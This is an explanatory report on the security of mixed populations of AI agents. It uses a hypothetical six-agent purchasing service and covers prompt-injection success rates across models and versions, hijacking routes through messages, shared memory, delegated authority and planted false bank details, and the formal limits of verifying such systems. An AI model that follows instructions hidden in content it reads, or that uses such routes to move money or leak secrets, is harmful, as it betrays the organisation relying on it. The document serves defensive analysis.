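# Assuring the security of mixed populations of AI agents

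## What a mixed population of AI agents is and what assuring its security requires

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, instructions, tools and memory that let it take actions such as searching a database, sending an email, editing a file or moving money. Organisations now use several agents on one task, and these agents often differ. They may run on models from different companies, such as Anthropic and Google, and only some may have received an upgrade or hold a particular password. Agents form a population if their actions can affect one another, directly or through shared data and tools. A population is homogeneous if all its agents have the same set-up, and heterogeneous, or mixed, if their set-ups differ.

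The people responsible for such a population want to be able to claim that certain things will not happen in it, even when somebody tries to cause them. Checking every agent is not enough to support this claim, because a check covers only the agent as it was at the time, with the agents then around it. Agents that pass alone can still fail together, and there are far too many possible combinations to test them all. Researchers have yet to establish what evidence would justify the claim.

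### What an agent is made of and how agents differ

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the parts of an agent. An agent is usually built around a large language model, which takes in and produces text. The model is connected to external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning workflow, and the agent has privileges that let it operate other systems. Whatever the tools and memory return is added to the same text that the model works from, so an attacker can hide instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. This is called prompt injection. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Studies count attempts and goals differently, so their rates are rarely directly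 comparable.

Agents can differ in model, model version, configuration and state, and each of these can change how secure an agent is.

Agents running on different models can differ widely in how often they are hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, and the success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gap may not come entirely from the models, because participants chose where to spend their effort, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with step-by-step reasoning on while Opus 4.5 ran with it off.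 Still, the ranking of the models stayed largely stable through the competition, and their scores on a hard science test predicted that ranking poorly.

A version is one release of a model. An upgrade can replace the version an agent runs on while the agent keeps its name and its job. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, of which 45 per cent worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer version, because people developed some of the attacks against the older one. But those make up at most 14 per cent of the collection, so they cannot by themselves explain the 29-point gap.

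Upgrades can also make things worse, so a result for one version is at best a rough guide to the next. VentureBeat compared what developers disclosed in 2026 and noted that OpenAI's score for robustness to known injection attacks fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. Read as failure rates, that is a rise from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 against attacks on coding agents. Opus 5 then improved on Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan. Alignment risk, roughly the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, can also rise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates this risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

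Configuration covers an agent's instructions, tools, permissions and settings, as distinct from the model it runs on. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running on Opus 4.8, about 31 per cent of the time without its safeguards and 0.5 per cent of the time with them. Turning off the model's reasoning as well brought the figure to zero in all 129 test environments. Dziemian and colleagues found the reverse for the Chinese model Kimi K2, where 35 per cent of the replayed attacks succeeded without reasoning and 30 per cent with it. The differences are small and come from unlike tests, but they are a reason not to call turning reasoning off safer without specifying the model. Instructions also matter. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where standing safety instructions precede the conversation, than through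 the programming interface without them. Permissions determine what a hijacked agent can do, so an agent without a bank credential cannot itself make a payment, however easily an attacker can fool it.

An agent's state is the context (the text now in front of the model), memory, credentials and unfinished tasks it carries at a given moment. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) treats memory as a security boundary because persistent memory lets earlier content shape later decisions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Peigné and colleagues in which seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory while an attacker tried to spread malicious instructions among them and cause an explosion. With no defence, the system withstood the attack in 76.7 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 83.3 per cent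 when the experimenters planted in each agent's memory a made-up episode in which it had safely refused such an instruction, and to 90.0 per cent when the agent also warned its peers in that episode. Presumably, a hostile false memory can also harm an agent. Outdated credentials are another risk. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission checks from start-up, and an attacker who has compromised one of its components uses the old approvals to reach account functions.

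An agent condition consists of one agent's model, version, configuration and state. The population state is the conditions of all agents at one moment. The mix is a coarser description of which models, versions and configurations the population contains, and in what proportions. Six agents with identical set-ups have a uniform mix, but their states come to differ once they begin work, because each reads and remembers different things.

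Even a complete description of an agent's condition is not enough to predict exactly what it will do, because models generate their output partly at random. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded once often did not work when repeated on the same model. An agent's condition determines how likely it is to fail, and one run without a failure is weak evidence about that likelihood.

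### A purchasing service with six agents

Suppose a company hands its purchasing to six agents.

| Agent | Job | Contact with outsiders, money or other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Turns staff requests into orders | Reads whatever staff write |
| Supplier search | Finds sellers and prices | Reads web pages and catalogues |
| Negotiation | Agrees terms | Exchanges messages with sellers and their agents |
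| Payment | Sends money | Holds the bank credential |
| Audit | Compares payments with orders and approvals | Reads the other agents' records |
| Coordination | Assigns tasks and passes on results | Instructs the other five |

Each agent can run on any of 4 models, in an old or a current version, and can have any of 5 configurations. Its memory can be empty, ordinary (holding records of honest past work) or contaminated (holding something an attacker planted, such as a note that a familiar supplier has changed banks). These three states are a drastic simplification, because real memories can be in endlessly many. Above all, the company wants no payment to go to an account it has not approved.

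The service is invented, but the Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar one. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. This scenario is also hypothetical, but six security agencies thought it likely enough to warn about.

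### How one agent affects another

An attacker can get the purchasing service to pay a false account without reaching the payment agent. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes the routes by which influence travels, and four of them matter here.

Messages are the most obvious channel. For example, the search agent reads a supplier's page that contains false bank details and passes a summary to the negotiation agent. Yang and colleagues stress that passing content between agents is safe only if the receiving agent can still tell who sent it, where the content came from and what the task is for. Summaries tend to drop this information. After two or three summaries, "a web page gave this account number" can become "this is the supplier's account number".

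Shared memory has the same effect, but with a delay. If the search agent writes the false number into common notes, the payment agent may pick it up a week later, after the malicious page has gone. Investigators then have to trace where a note came from as well as who sent which message.

An agent can also act through another agent's authority. The negotiation agent has no bank credential, but it can ask the coordination agent to have an invoice paid. The payment agent, which has a credential, may then assume that the company has authorized the request. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that acts for an unprivileged party in this way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists the passing of tool permissions along chains of delegation as one reason such systems are hard to bound.

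The company might also require a group decision, in which the negotiation, audit and coordination agents must all confirm a new account. If all three consult the same contaminated note, or run on the same model with the same weakness, their agreement is little more reliable than one agent's opinion. Yang and colleagues make this point about votes and consensus in general, and it gives reason to doubt the assumption that a homogeneous population is safer because it is simpler.

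In all four cases, no single agent needs to know everything that is happening. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) gives an example about secrecy rather than payments. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent writes a report from it, and a sales agent sends the report out. Each step is ordinary work, and the sales agent may have no record of what the accounting agent read.

Not every failure in a group of agents is caused by their interaction. If a planted web page would have fooled the payment agent working alone, its interaction with the other five agents did not cause the failure. Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers, where the comparison makes sense, to remove the link between agents and see whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears.

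### Closed and open populations

A closed population has one operator who decides which agents belong to it, while an open one, such as a public marketplace for agents, admits agents that strangers build and run. The operator of a closed population can at least list its members, look up their versions and withdraw their credentials. In an open population, nobody may be able to do this, and members can have conflicting interests even when none has broken a rule.

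Openness also weakens the familiar guarantee that a system works correctly as long as fewer than some fraction of its members are malicious. Yang and colleagues point out that this fraction means little until someone has decided who counts as a member. If joining is easy, an attacker can add agents until the malicious fraction reaches the limit and the guarantee no longer applies.

The purchasing service is closed, but less so than it appears from its six-row table. Its negotiation agent corresponds with sellers' agents, and the company knows nothing about the condition of those agents. Some agents can also start sub-agents, so even a closed population may grow without anyone deciding that it should.

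### Multi-agent security as a field

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a network of at least two AI agents that make their own decisions and affect one another by communicating or by changing their shared environment. Each agent may know things the others do not. They define multi-agent security as "the study of security challenges in multi-agent systems". It covers threats that arise or grow through interaction, defences against them, trade-offs between security, performance and coordination, the design of secure protocols and environments, and how agents interact with people and institutions.

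They want a separate field because securing agents one at a time misses these threats, and the relevant knowledge is scattered across disciplines. Cryptographers know how parties who distrust one another can compute something together and how a network can reach agreement when some members lie, but their threat models do not cover agents that converse in free-form language. Research on AI security has mostly studied single models. Game theorists and network scientists each have other relevant knowledge.

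The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take nearly the opposite view and want organisations to secure agents within established cyber security frameworks, not as a standalone discipline. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the agencies are advising people who run systems today, for whom access control and logging are still the best tools available. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that traditional techniques can stop many attacks on agents but that some attacks are new in kind. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that they are anticipating threats few people have yet seen in practice, so part of their argument is a forecast. Their argument about interaction does not depend on that forecast, as the chemistry laboratory example shows.

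### Testing and assurance

A security property specifies what must not happen even when someone tries to cause it. This last condition separates security from ordinary reliability. A purchasing service that pays the right account 99.9 per cent of the time may be reliable enough for honest business, but an attacker will look for the remaining cases and produce them on purpose. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of its 37 scored scenarios.

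The purchasing property also concerns a sequence of events rather than a single act. A payment's legitimacy depends on whether the company approved the account beforehand and whether the record of that approval is genuine, and the payment alone doesn't show either. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security in general is a property of behaviour over time and across components.

A threat model describes the attacker that a system must withstand. Yang and colleagues require it to specify the attacker's position, what the attacker can control and for how long, and which party and property need protection. An attacker of the purchasing service might be a supplier who controls only a web page, or an employee who types a request. A stronger attacker might already control the negotiation agent, or the store where all six agents keep their notes. A defence that stops the supplier may do nothing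 against someone who can rewrite the notes, so the claim that the service is secure has no definite meaning until the company specifies an attacker.

Testing can show that a property does not hold under the tested condition, but if no attack succeeds, the testers learn only that those attacks did not work on those runs. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks, adapted to the defence they target, have defeated defences once reported to have an attack success rate of zero. For every model they tested, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in step with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

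Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in a security property, meaning that failures are absent or rare. Test results can be part of the evidence, but there must also be a reason to extend them to cases that were not tested. If the claim is that failures are rare, that reason might be statistical, which requires a defensible account of how testers chose their cases and of an attacker who does not choose cases at random. A claim that failures are absent requires a reason why no agent's behaviour could break the property. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* observes that provable defences in other areas rest on an explicit assumption, such as that large numbers are difficult to factor or that attackers cannot alter a core of the system, and that it is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI agents.

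One could try to make this argument for the purchasing service by having the bank's software refuse any account missing from a register that only a human in the finance department can write to. The argument then depends on the refusal working, the agents being unable to change the register, and the human not relying on a summary written by the contaminated search agent. It no longer depends on the payment agent resisting persuasion. If somebody later allows the coordination agent to add accounts, perhaps to save the finance department time, the main premise, that agents cannot change the register, becomes false, even though all six agents may still pass their individual tests.

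## How many combinations there are and what checking them costs

The number of population states grows by multiplication, so even the invented purchasing service, with six agents and a crude three-way description of memory, has trillions of them. How much that matters depends on what the company wants to know, because some questions about trillions of states are easy to answer, while at least one question about three agents has no general method of solution.

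### Counting the purchasing service

Any model, version, configuration and kind of memory can be combined, so one agent in the service has 4 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 120 possible conditions. A tester who ran one test a second would check them all in two minutes.

Two agents in distinct roles have 120 × 120 = 14,400 joint conditions, and each further agent multiplies that number by 120. Six agents therefore have 120⁶ population states, or about 2.99 × 10¹². Testing them all at one per second would take about 94,600 years, and adding a seventh agent would raise that to about 11 million years.

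This count correctly distinguishes a contaminated memory in the payment agent from one in the audit agent. If the company instead ran six copies of a general purchasing agent, any of which could take any job, only the number of agents in each condition would matter. The number of ways to spread six interchangeable agents over 120 conditions is C(125, 6), the number of ways to choose 6 things from 125, or about 4.69 × 10⁹. If the six agents were identical and always had the same kind of memory as each other, the population would have only 120 states.

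| Population | Calculation | States | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents in distinct roles | 120⁶ | 2.99 × 10¹² | 94,600 years |
| Three pairs, interchangeable within each pair | C(121, 2)³ | 3.83 × 10¹¹ | 12,100 years |
| Two groups of three, interchangeable within each group | C(122, 3)² | 8.72 × 10¹⁰ | 2,760 years |
| Six interchangeable agents | C(125, 6) | 4.69 × 10⁹ | 149 years |
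| Six interchangeable agents sharing one set-up, memories free to differ | 40 × C(8, 6) | 1,120 | 19 minutes |
| Six identical agents in step | 120 | 120 | 2 minutes |

Treating the six agents as interchangeable cuts the number of combinations by a factor of 637 here. The factor can never exceed 720, the number of ways to order six agents. Most of the total reduction comes from giving all six agents the same model, version and configuration.

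One test a second is an arbitrary rate. A million tests running in parallel at that rate would cover all 120⁶ states in 35 days and, at one cent a test, would cost about 30 billion dollars. That is far too much for a purchasing department, but it is physically possible. The stronger reason nobody can test everything is that 120⁶ leaves out most of what can vary.

### What the count leaves out

The biggest omission from the count of combinations is the input. In any population state, a staff request, a web page or a seller's message can arrive. These are all free text, so no finite list could usefully cover them.

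The order of events also matters, because the audit agent may read the approval record before or after the negotiation agent changes it. If each of the six agents takes only three steps, and the steps can interleave freely, there are 18!/(3!)⁶ possible orders, about 137 billion. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, uses records of what agents read and wrote to find and classify inconsistencies in shared data. This does not require listing all the orders, but it covers only the runs that took place.

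Six agents also have 30 possible one-way links between them, and each link can be open or closed, which gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, communication patterns. Agents can also leave or join. Counting "absent" as a 121st condition for each agent covers departures and adds only 5 per cent to the count. Agents that join from outside are harder to account for, because nobody at the company can say how many conditions a seller's agent has. Output is also partly random, so each state needs many runs, which could multiply the work by a hundred.

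The count already includes some of the states that upgrades create. Six agents, each on an old or a current version, form 64 patterns, of which 62 are mixed. A company that always upgrades its agents in the same order will see only 7 of the 64. But the count leaves out agents that are partway through an upgrade. An agent may run the new version while its unfinished tasks and cached permissions date from the old one. Adding "half upgraded" as a third version raises the total to 180⁶, or about 3.4 × 10¹³, which is eleven times as many states.

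### A large space and a hard problem

A question is not necessarily hard just because it covers a huge number of cases. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, but engineers don't need to test them all because they can reason from the circuit's structure.

Model checking automates this kind of reasoning for systems with interacting parts. An engineer describes the system as a graph whose nodes are possible states and whose arrows are the steps between them, and writes the property to be checked as a logical formula, for example that no reachable state contains a payment to an unapproved account. A program then decides whether the graph satisfies the formula. *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, gives a procedure whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the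 formula and the size of the graph.

Six agents with 120 conditions each can be described in six lists with 720 entries in all, but the graph of their joint behaviour can have 2.99 × 10¹² nodes. Researchers call this growth state explosion. About ten years after the invention of model checking, Clarke, Grumberg and Long wrote in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that the earliest checkers could handle only a few thousand states, and that the limit had since risen dramatically. By 2013, according to Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, symbolic checkers, which store large sets of states in compressed form instead of listing them, could handle around 10¹⁵ states and more.

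That is several hundred times the size of the purchasing service. If the company could write exact rules for how each agent moves from one state to the next, a checker from 2013 might well be able to check it. Nobody has such rules for a language model, which is a bigger obstacle than the number of states.

Tools for verifying current agents are still limited. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. Model checkers had handled single-agent plans of 5 to 30 actions. Another tool, AgentProof, checked graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only for single-agent workflows fixed in advance. Only two of the studies verified systems with several agents, and both modelled the whole system as one machine that takes one step at a time, so neither treated the agents as separate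 parties with their own knowledge and aims.

### How the difficulty depends on the question

Dantas and colleagues also collected the theoretical results on how having several agents affects how hard verification is. They describe going from one agent to many as changing the problem's complexity class, rather than just making the problem larger.

Model checking one agent takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For several components running together, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the components. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for these problems. The cost is still only proportional to the size of the joint graph. The PSPACE result describes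 the same state explosion, but measures the cost against the components' 720 entries instead of the joint graph's 2.99 × 10¹² nodes.

Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL) can express questions about what a coalition of agents can force, whatever the other agents do. For example, can the payment and audit agents together guarantee that no money ever goes to an unapproved account, even if an attacker controls the other four agents? Can an attacker who controls the search and negotiation agents force such a payment? To answer these questions, a checker needs a game structure, which lists the states, the moves open to each agent in each state, and the state that each combination of moves leads to.

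If every agent can see the whole state, checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time in the size of the formula and the game structure. Dantas and colleagues also list the time as polynomial in the number of agents, which is misleading because it is true only after someone has written out the game structure, and the purchasing service's structure already has 120⁶ states. Checking ATL\*, an extension that can express more complicated patterns over time, is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

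If agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen, ATL model checking is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This claim rested on unpublished work for years until *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave a formal proof. The proof turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game with three agents and finitely many states. Agents 1 and 2 form a team that must avoid an error state, while agent 3 chooses which way the game branches. The branches, laid side by side, encode the cells of the machine's tape. Agent 1 cannot tell certain pairs of neighbouring branches apart, so it must act the same way in both, and the same is true of agent 2 for other pairs. These constraints carry information from cell to cell, and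 the team can avoid the error state only by simulating the machine's computation correctly. The team can avoid it for ever exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for all machines.

Three agents are enough to make the problem undecidable, so the undecidability does not come from adding states or agents. Dantas and colleagues call this combination of limited view and perfect recall the realistic case for agents built on language models, because such agents do not see one another's internal reasoning. They are right about the limited view, but perfect recall is less realistic. An agent with a fixed memory limit has only finitely many strategies on a finite game structure, so a checker could in principle try them all, though the number would be enormous. Undecidability also rules out only a method that works for every system, and particular kinds of system can still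 be tractable. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved that the problem becomes decidable again when observation is hierarchical, roughly when the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least everything the next one sees. The purchasing service does not fit this pattern, because the search agent reads web pages that the negotiation agent never sees, and the negotiation agent reads messages that the search agent never sees.

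The company can also check, more crudely, whether a payment to an unapproved account would be possible if every agent did the worst that its permissions allow. The answer depends only on which states the system can reach, not on what each agent knows, and an algorithm can always decide it for a finite model. However, this check produces false alarms, because the agents might never behave that way.

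### Verifying identical agents in any number

The operator of a public marketplace does not know how many agents will join, so checking a population of one fixed size is not enough. Parameterised verification means checking whether a property holds for every possible number of agents built from the same template. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that this problem is undecidable in general, even when every agent is a finite-state machine.

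Esparza (2014) sketches why in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*. Each agent simulates one cell of a Turing machine's tape and exchanges messages with its left and right neighbours. If the machine accepts its input, it uses only finitely many cells, so a large enough crowd of agents will reach the accepting state; if it does not accept, no crowd will. A method that could decide whether any size of crowd reaches that state could therefore decide whether any Turing machine accepts its input, which no method can do. The argument relies on agents having neighbours, which usually means that each has its own number. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) likewise names the agents' identities and the structure of their communication as the two crucial ingredients of Apt and Kozen's proof.

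When agents are anonymous and interchangeable, three shortcuts become available.

Symmetry reduction uses the fact that renaming identical agents does not change how the system behaves. To check that no two agents ever hold the same credential, it is enough to check agents 1 and 2, because any other pair would behave the same way.

Counting reduces the number of combinations further by recording only how many agents are in each state, not which agents. For 100 agents with 3 possible memory states each, this leaves 5,151 combinations instead of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

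A cutoff is a population size for which checking a property in populations up to that size also determines whether it holds in all larger ones. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that in one class of systems the cutoff is the number of agents named in the property. This is because any additional agent can copy agent 1, and so adds no behaviour that the smaller system lacks. In their example, robots with faulty position sensors run along separate tracks, and the property is that a robot which halts knows that every other robot is in the goal region. After an hour, an ordinary checker had not finished building the model for 90 robots. Checking two robots took less than 0.1 seconds and was enough to determine whether the property holds for any number of robots.

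The restrictions are severe, though. In that class, either one agent acts alone or all agents act together, so no agent can send a message to just one other. *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio) describes these assumptions as strong. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, 2016) lists known cutoffs for other classes. For rings in which agents pass a token that carries no information, checking between 2 and 5 agents is enough. Once the token carries a value, the problem is undecidable again, even if the agents are identical and the ring runs in only one direction. AI agents pass content to one another, so uniformity alone is unlikely to make a population of them easy to verify.

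Some cutoffs are also too large to use. Suppose an agent may take certain steps only when at least one other agent is in a particular state. Bloem and colleagues give a cutoff for such systems equal to the number of states of one agent plus two. If each agent has 120 states, the cutoff is 122 agents, which have more than 10²⁵³ joint states. Aminof, Kotek and colleagues (2017) proved in *Parameterized model checking of rendezvous systems* that this cutoff cannot be lowered in general. They also proved that a single machine can represent the behaviour of populations of all sizes with far fewer states, but in this example it would still need on the order of 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, which is far too many to check.

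### What differences among agents do to the shortcuts

A single agent that differs from the rest can change how hard it is to check a population. Esparza compares how hard it is, under several ways of communicating, to decide whether any agent in a crowd of unknown size can reach an unsafe state. The "leader" is one agent that differs from the others from the start, like the coordination agent in the purchasing service.

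| How agents communicate | All agents identical | One distinct leader |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store without locks | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Messages between two agents | Polynomial time | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Shared store with locks | EXPSPACE-complete | No real change, since the crowd can produce its own leader |
| Broadcast to everyone | Decidable, but the time outgrows every primitive recursive function | No real change, for the same reason |

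Answers to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but there is no known quick way to find them. EXPSPACE-complete problems can need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the agent's description. The primitive recursive functions include every tower of exponentials of fixed height, so the problem in the last row is decidable in theory but not in practice. When messages pass between two agents, adding one coordinator moves the problem from the easiest class in the table to one that provably has no polynomial-time solution.

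*Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) notes that verifying a system for any number of participants is sometimes easier than verifying it for a known number. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* recounts one such case, in which programs share a register without locks and verification is decidable for an unknown number of programs but undecidable for a fixed number.

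If the agents fall into a few types, we can still count how many agents of each type have each memory, instead of tracking every agent separately. With 100 agents and 3 possible memories each, a population of one type has 5,151 states, and two types of 50 have about 1.8 million. Ten types of ten have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸, and 100 agents that all differ have about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A large population with two or three types therefore still has far fewer states than one in which every agent is different. In a population of six, grouping hardly reduces the number of states because each group is too small, as the table for the purchasing service shows.

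Part of the theory also holds for mixed populations. Aminof and colleagues allow any fixed number of process types and still find decidable cases, but they also prove that some of these systems have no cutoff, even when every process can communicate with every other. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (2017) gives cutoffs for systems with one agent of type A and many of type B. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) gives cutoff procedures for three classes of populations in which agents have roles, though the general problem remains undecidable. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) obtains decidability for a class of systems without using cutoffs.

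A type in these theorems is a finite template that every member follows exactly. The template can allow for upgrades, since the version can be part of the agent's state and the upgrade one of its steps. Free-text memory is harder to accommodate, because two agents of the same type that have read different web pages are in different states. If practically every agent is in its own state, counting the agents in each state saves little beyond not having to track which agent is which. Agents that address particular other agents, for example by following a note to "ask the agent that handled the last invoice", also bring back the identities that made the problem undecidable.

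### Whether most combinations behave alike

All of this would matter much less if nearly all of the 2.99 × 10¹² states behaved alike, and sometimes they do for an identifiable reason. For example, if the bank's software enforces a register of approved accounts that no agent can alter, the payment agent's model does not affect where money can go.

A checker can exploit this by assuming that a model may produce any output. Dantas and colleagues describe a tool, AgentVerify, that does this by treating the language model as an unpredictable component inside a finite machine. For the payment property, the checker can then ignore the choice of model, its version and the contents of memory, because they affect only which outputs are likely. It must still cover each agent's 5 configurations, which determine the agent's permissions. Six agents have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of configurations, which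 take a little over four hours to check at one per second.

The reply is much weaker when it rests on experience, meaning that someone has seen a few thousand combinations behave alike and infers that the rest will too. Kouvaros (2015), in *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*, warns that additional agents may interfere with a system unpredictably and violate a property that held with fewer agents. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example in which all the agents are identical and follow a small set of rules. No agent can enter a particular state in any population of up to 15, but one can in a population of 16. A tester who had tried every size from 1 to 15 would have wrongly concluded that the state could never be reached.

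Knowing that most states behave the same is even less reassuring when there is an attacker. If only one state in a billion behaved differently, the purchasing service would still have about 3,000 such states, and an attacker who can plant a note in an agent's memory can influence which state the service is in. There is evidence from ordinary software that most faults depend on only a few settings at once, which is a good reason to test small combinations first. But that evidence covers faults that people came across, and an attacker may be looking for faults that they did not.

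Whether two states are alike also depends on the claim and the property being checked. The models in the hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran were all alike in whether an attack could ever work, but very different in how often attacks worked. An unalterable register makes the purchasing service's states alike with respect to where money can go, but it doesn't affect whether the negotiation agent reveals the company's highest acceptable price to a seller. For that property, the model, the version and the memory all matter again, unless somebody finds another reason to set them aside.

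## Why agents that are secure alone can be insecure together

The negotiation agent's highest acceptable price is a secret. Computer scientists first proved that a system made of secure parts can be insecure when they were studying how to protect secrets. In the 1980s, they were trying to build military computers that could handle classified and unclassified work side by side. Their systems were far simpler than agents built on language models, so we can see exactly how combining the parts makes the system insecure.

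### Connections that leak secrets

Noninterference requires that secret activity not affect what outsiders can see. Researchers call the people and programs with access to secrets "high" and the outsiders "low", and Mullins defines noninterference as the absence of any information flow from high to low. The negotiation agent would satisfy noninterference if sellers could receive the same messages whatever its price ceiling was. The usual attacker is a Trojan horse, a program planted on the high side that tries to signal to an accomplice on the low side.

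*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives an example of how a new connection can make a secure device insecure. The device combines two secret input bits with a random bit by exclusive or, which gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. It sends the result to a public output and the random bit to a secret output. The random bit makes the public output equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secrets are, so the device alone is provably secure. If somebody wires the secret output to the second secret input, the random bit enters the calculation twice and cancels out, so the public output is the first secret bit. The wire looks harmless because it connects a secret output to a secret input.

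McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, studied how properties of this kind behave when systems are joined. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, retells McCullough's example, in which two systems, A and B, each send one secret reply for every secret request they receive. An outsider can send A the command "cancel", which A acknowledges some time later. If A has no unanswered secret requests when it acknowledges the command, it can also send the outsider "nothing to cancel", but it doesn't have to. B works the same way, except that it sends no acknowledgement and checks for unanswered requests as soon as the command arrives.

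Neither system alone lets the outsider deduce anything about secret requests. If "nothing to cancel" appears, there may have been no secret requests, or many that were all answered. If it doesn't appear, the system may have left it out.

McCullough then connects the two systems so that each system's secret replies reach the other as new requests, and A's acknowledgement reaches B as its "cancel" command. A single secret request now circulates for ever. If messages travel instantly, one system always has an unanswered request, so they cannot both send "nothing to cancel". An outsider who sees that message from both therefore knows that nobody has made a secret request.

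McLean also worked out how much information can leak this way. Suppose each system answers so quickly that a Trojan horse can never keep it busy, and sends "nothing to cancel" half the time. Each system leaks nothing alone, but once they are connected, both send that message in 25 per cent of rounds if there is no secret request, and never if there is one. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per round. At one round a second, a Trojan horse could leak a 128-bit cryptographic key in about 13 minutes.

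### Which connections keep which properties

McLean compared four versions of noninterference under three kinds of connection. A "run" here is one complete history of a system's inputs and outputs.

| Property | What it requires | Side by side, unconnected | One feeds the other | Each feeds the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret history can accompany any possible public history | Kept | Kept | Kept |
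| Noninference | Deleting all secret activity from a possible run leaves a possible run | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Generalised noninterference | The secret inputs of one run can accompany the public inputs and outputs of any other | Kept | Kept | Not in general |
| Generalised noninference | A run stays possible without its secret inputs, perhaps with different secret outputs | Kept | Kept | Not in general |

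Feedback causes the problem because all four properties require alternative runs that an outsider can't rule out. In a one-way chain, B only has to accept what A sends, but with feedback A must also accept what B sends back at every step, which can eliminate the alternative runs that were hiding the secret. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a way to join systems with feedback that preserves it too.

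McLean's results also cover combinations of parts with different guarantees. If one guarantee implies the other, a one-way chain generally keeps the weaker one. Noninference and generalised noninterference do not imply each other, and a chain that mixes them is only guaranteed to satisfy generalised noninference, the weakest property in the table.

One could require a property that still holds under feedback. Researchers call this a hook-up property, a term from the title of McCullough's *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987). McCullough's candidate, restrictiveness, holds under feedback, but McLean considers it more complicated than separability, which also does. Separability forbids public events from affecting secret ones, so the negotiation agent could not keep a confidential record of a seller's offers, which makes the property useless for negotiating.

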